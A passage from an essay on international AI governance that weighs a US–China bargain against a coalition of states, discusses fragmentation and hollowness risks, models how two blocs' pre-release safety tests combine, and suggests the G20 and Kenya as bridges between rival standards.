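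A bargain between the United States and China would exclude more states and give them fewer ways to object. Under MIRI's two-state council, the two countries would make the rules for everyone. Its supporters can answer that a bargain that prevents ASI would protect people in Malawi as much as Americans, and that billions of people would gain more from safety than from a vote. This is a serious argument if the bargain works. But the two governments would also decide who else could build advanced AI, and other countries would have good reason to doubt their impartiality.

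Complaints about a coalition of rich states are easier to address than complaints about a bargain between the United States and China. The coalition's founders can add seats, pay for delegations and share computing centres without changing the agreement's purpose. If the United States and China gave other states a real vote, they would lose the control that makes a two-state bargain attractive to them.

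### Rival blocs and rival standards

If each superpower builds its own bloc, the world could end up with competing sets of rules. In *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, Alden and Chan (2025) call this the "fragmentation risk" and expect the most likely split to be between standards centred on the G7 group of rich democracies and standards led by China. They also describe a "hollowness risk" that the UN's panel and Global Dialogue include everybody but lack the resources to change anything. The two risks make each other worse, because states that give up on a weak universal body have more reason to form a bloc.

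Whether rival standards make AI more dangerous depends on how they apply. Suppose each bloc tests models before release, each test catches 90% of dangerous models, and the tests make mistakes independently. If a developer can release a model everywhere after passing either test, 19% of dangerous models will get through, compared with 1% if it has to pass both. Two standards could be safer than one, provided that neither bloc accepted the other's approval automatically.

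But a developer that serves only one bloc has to pass only that bloc's test, and a model trained there could still cause harm elsewhere. Companies would also press their governments to match the looser standard. The problem is worse for a cap on training, because neither bloc could confidently lower its own cap while the other's stayed high. Each bloc might also suspect the other's inspectors of covering for their own companies.

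Alden and Chan think the G20 could bring the blocs together, because it includes the G7, China and several influential middle powers. It at least gives the two sides a place to meet. States that belong to more than one bloc could do more of the practical work. Kenya, for example, helped to launch the international network of AI safety institutes and has joined China's organisation. It could propose the same incident form and testing methods in both, so that a company's results would mean the same thing in Shanghai and London.
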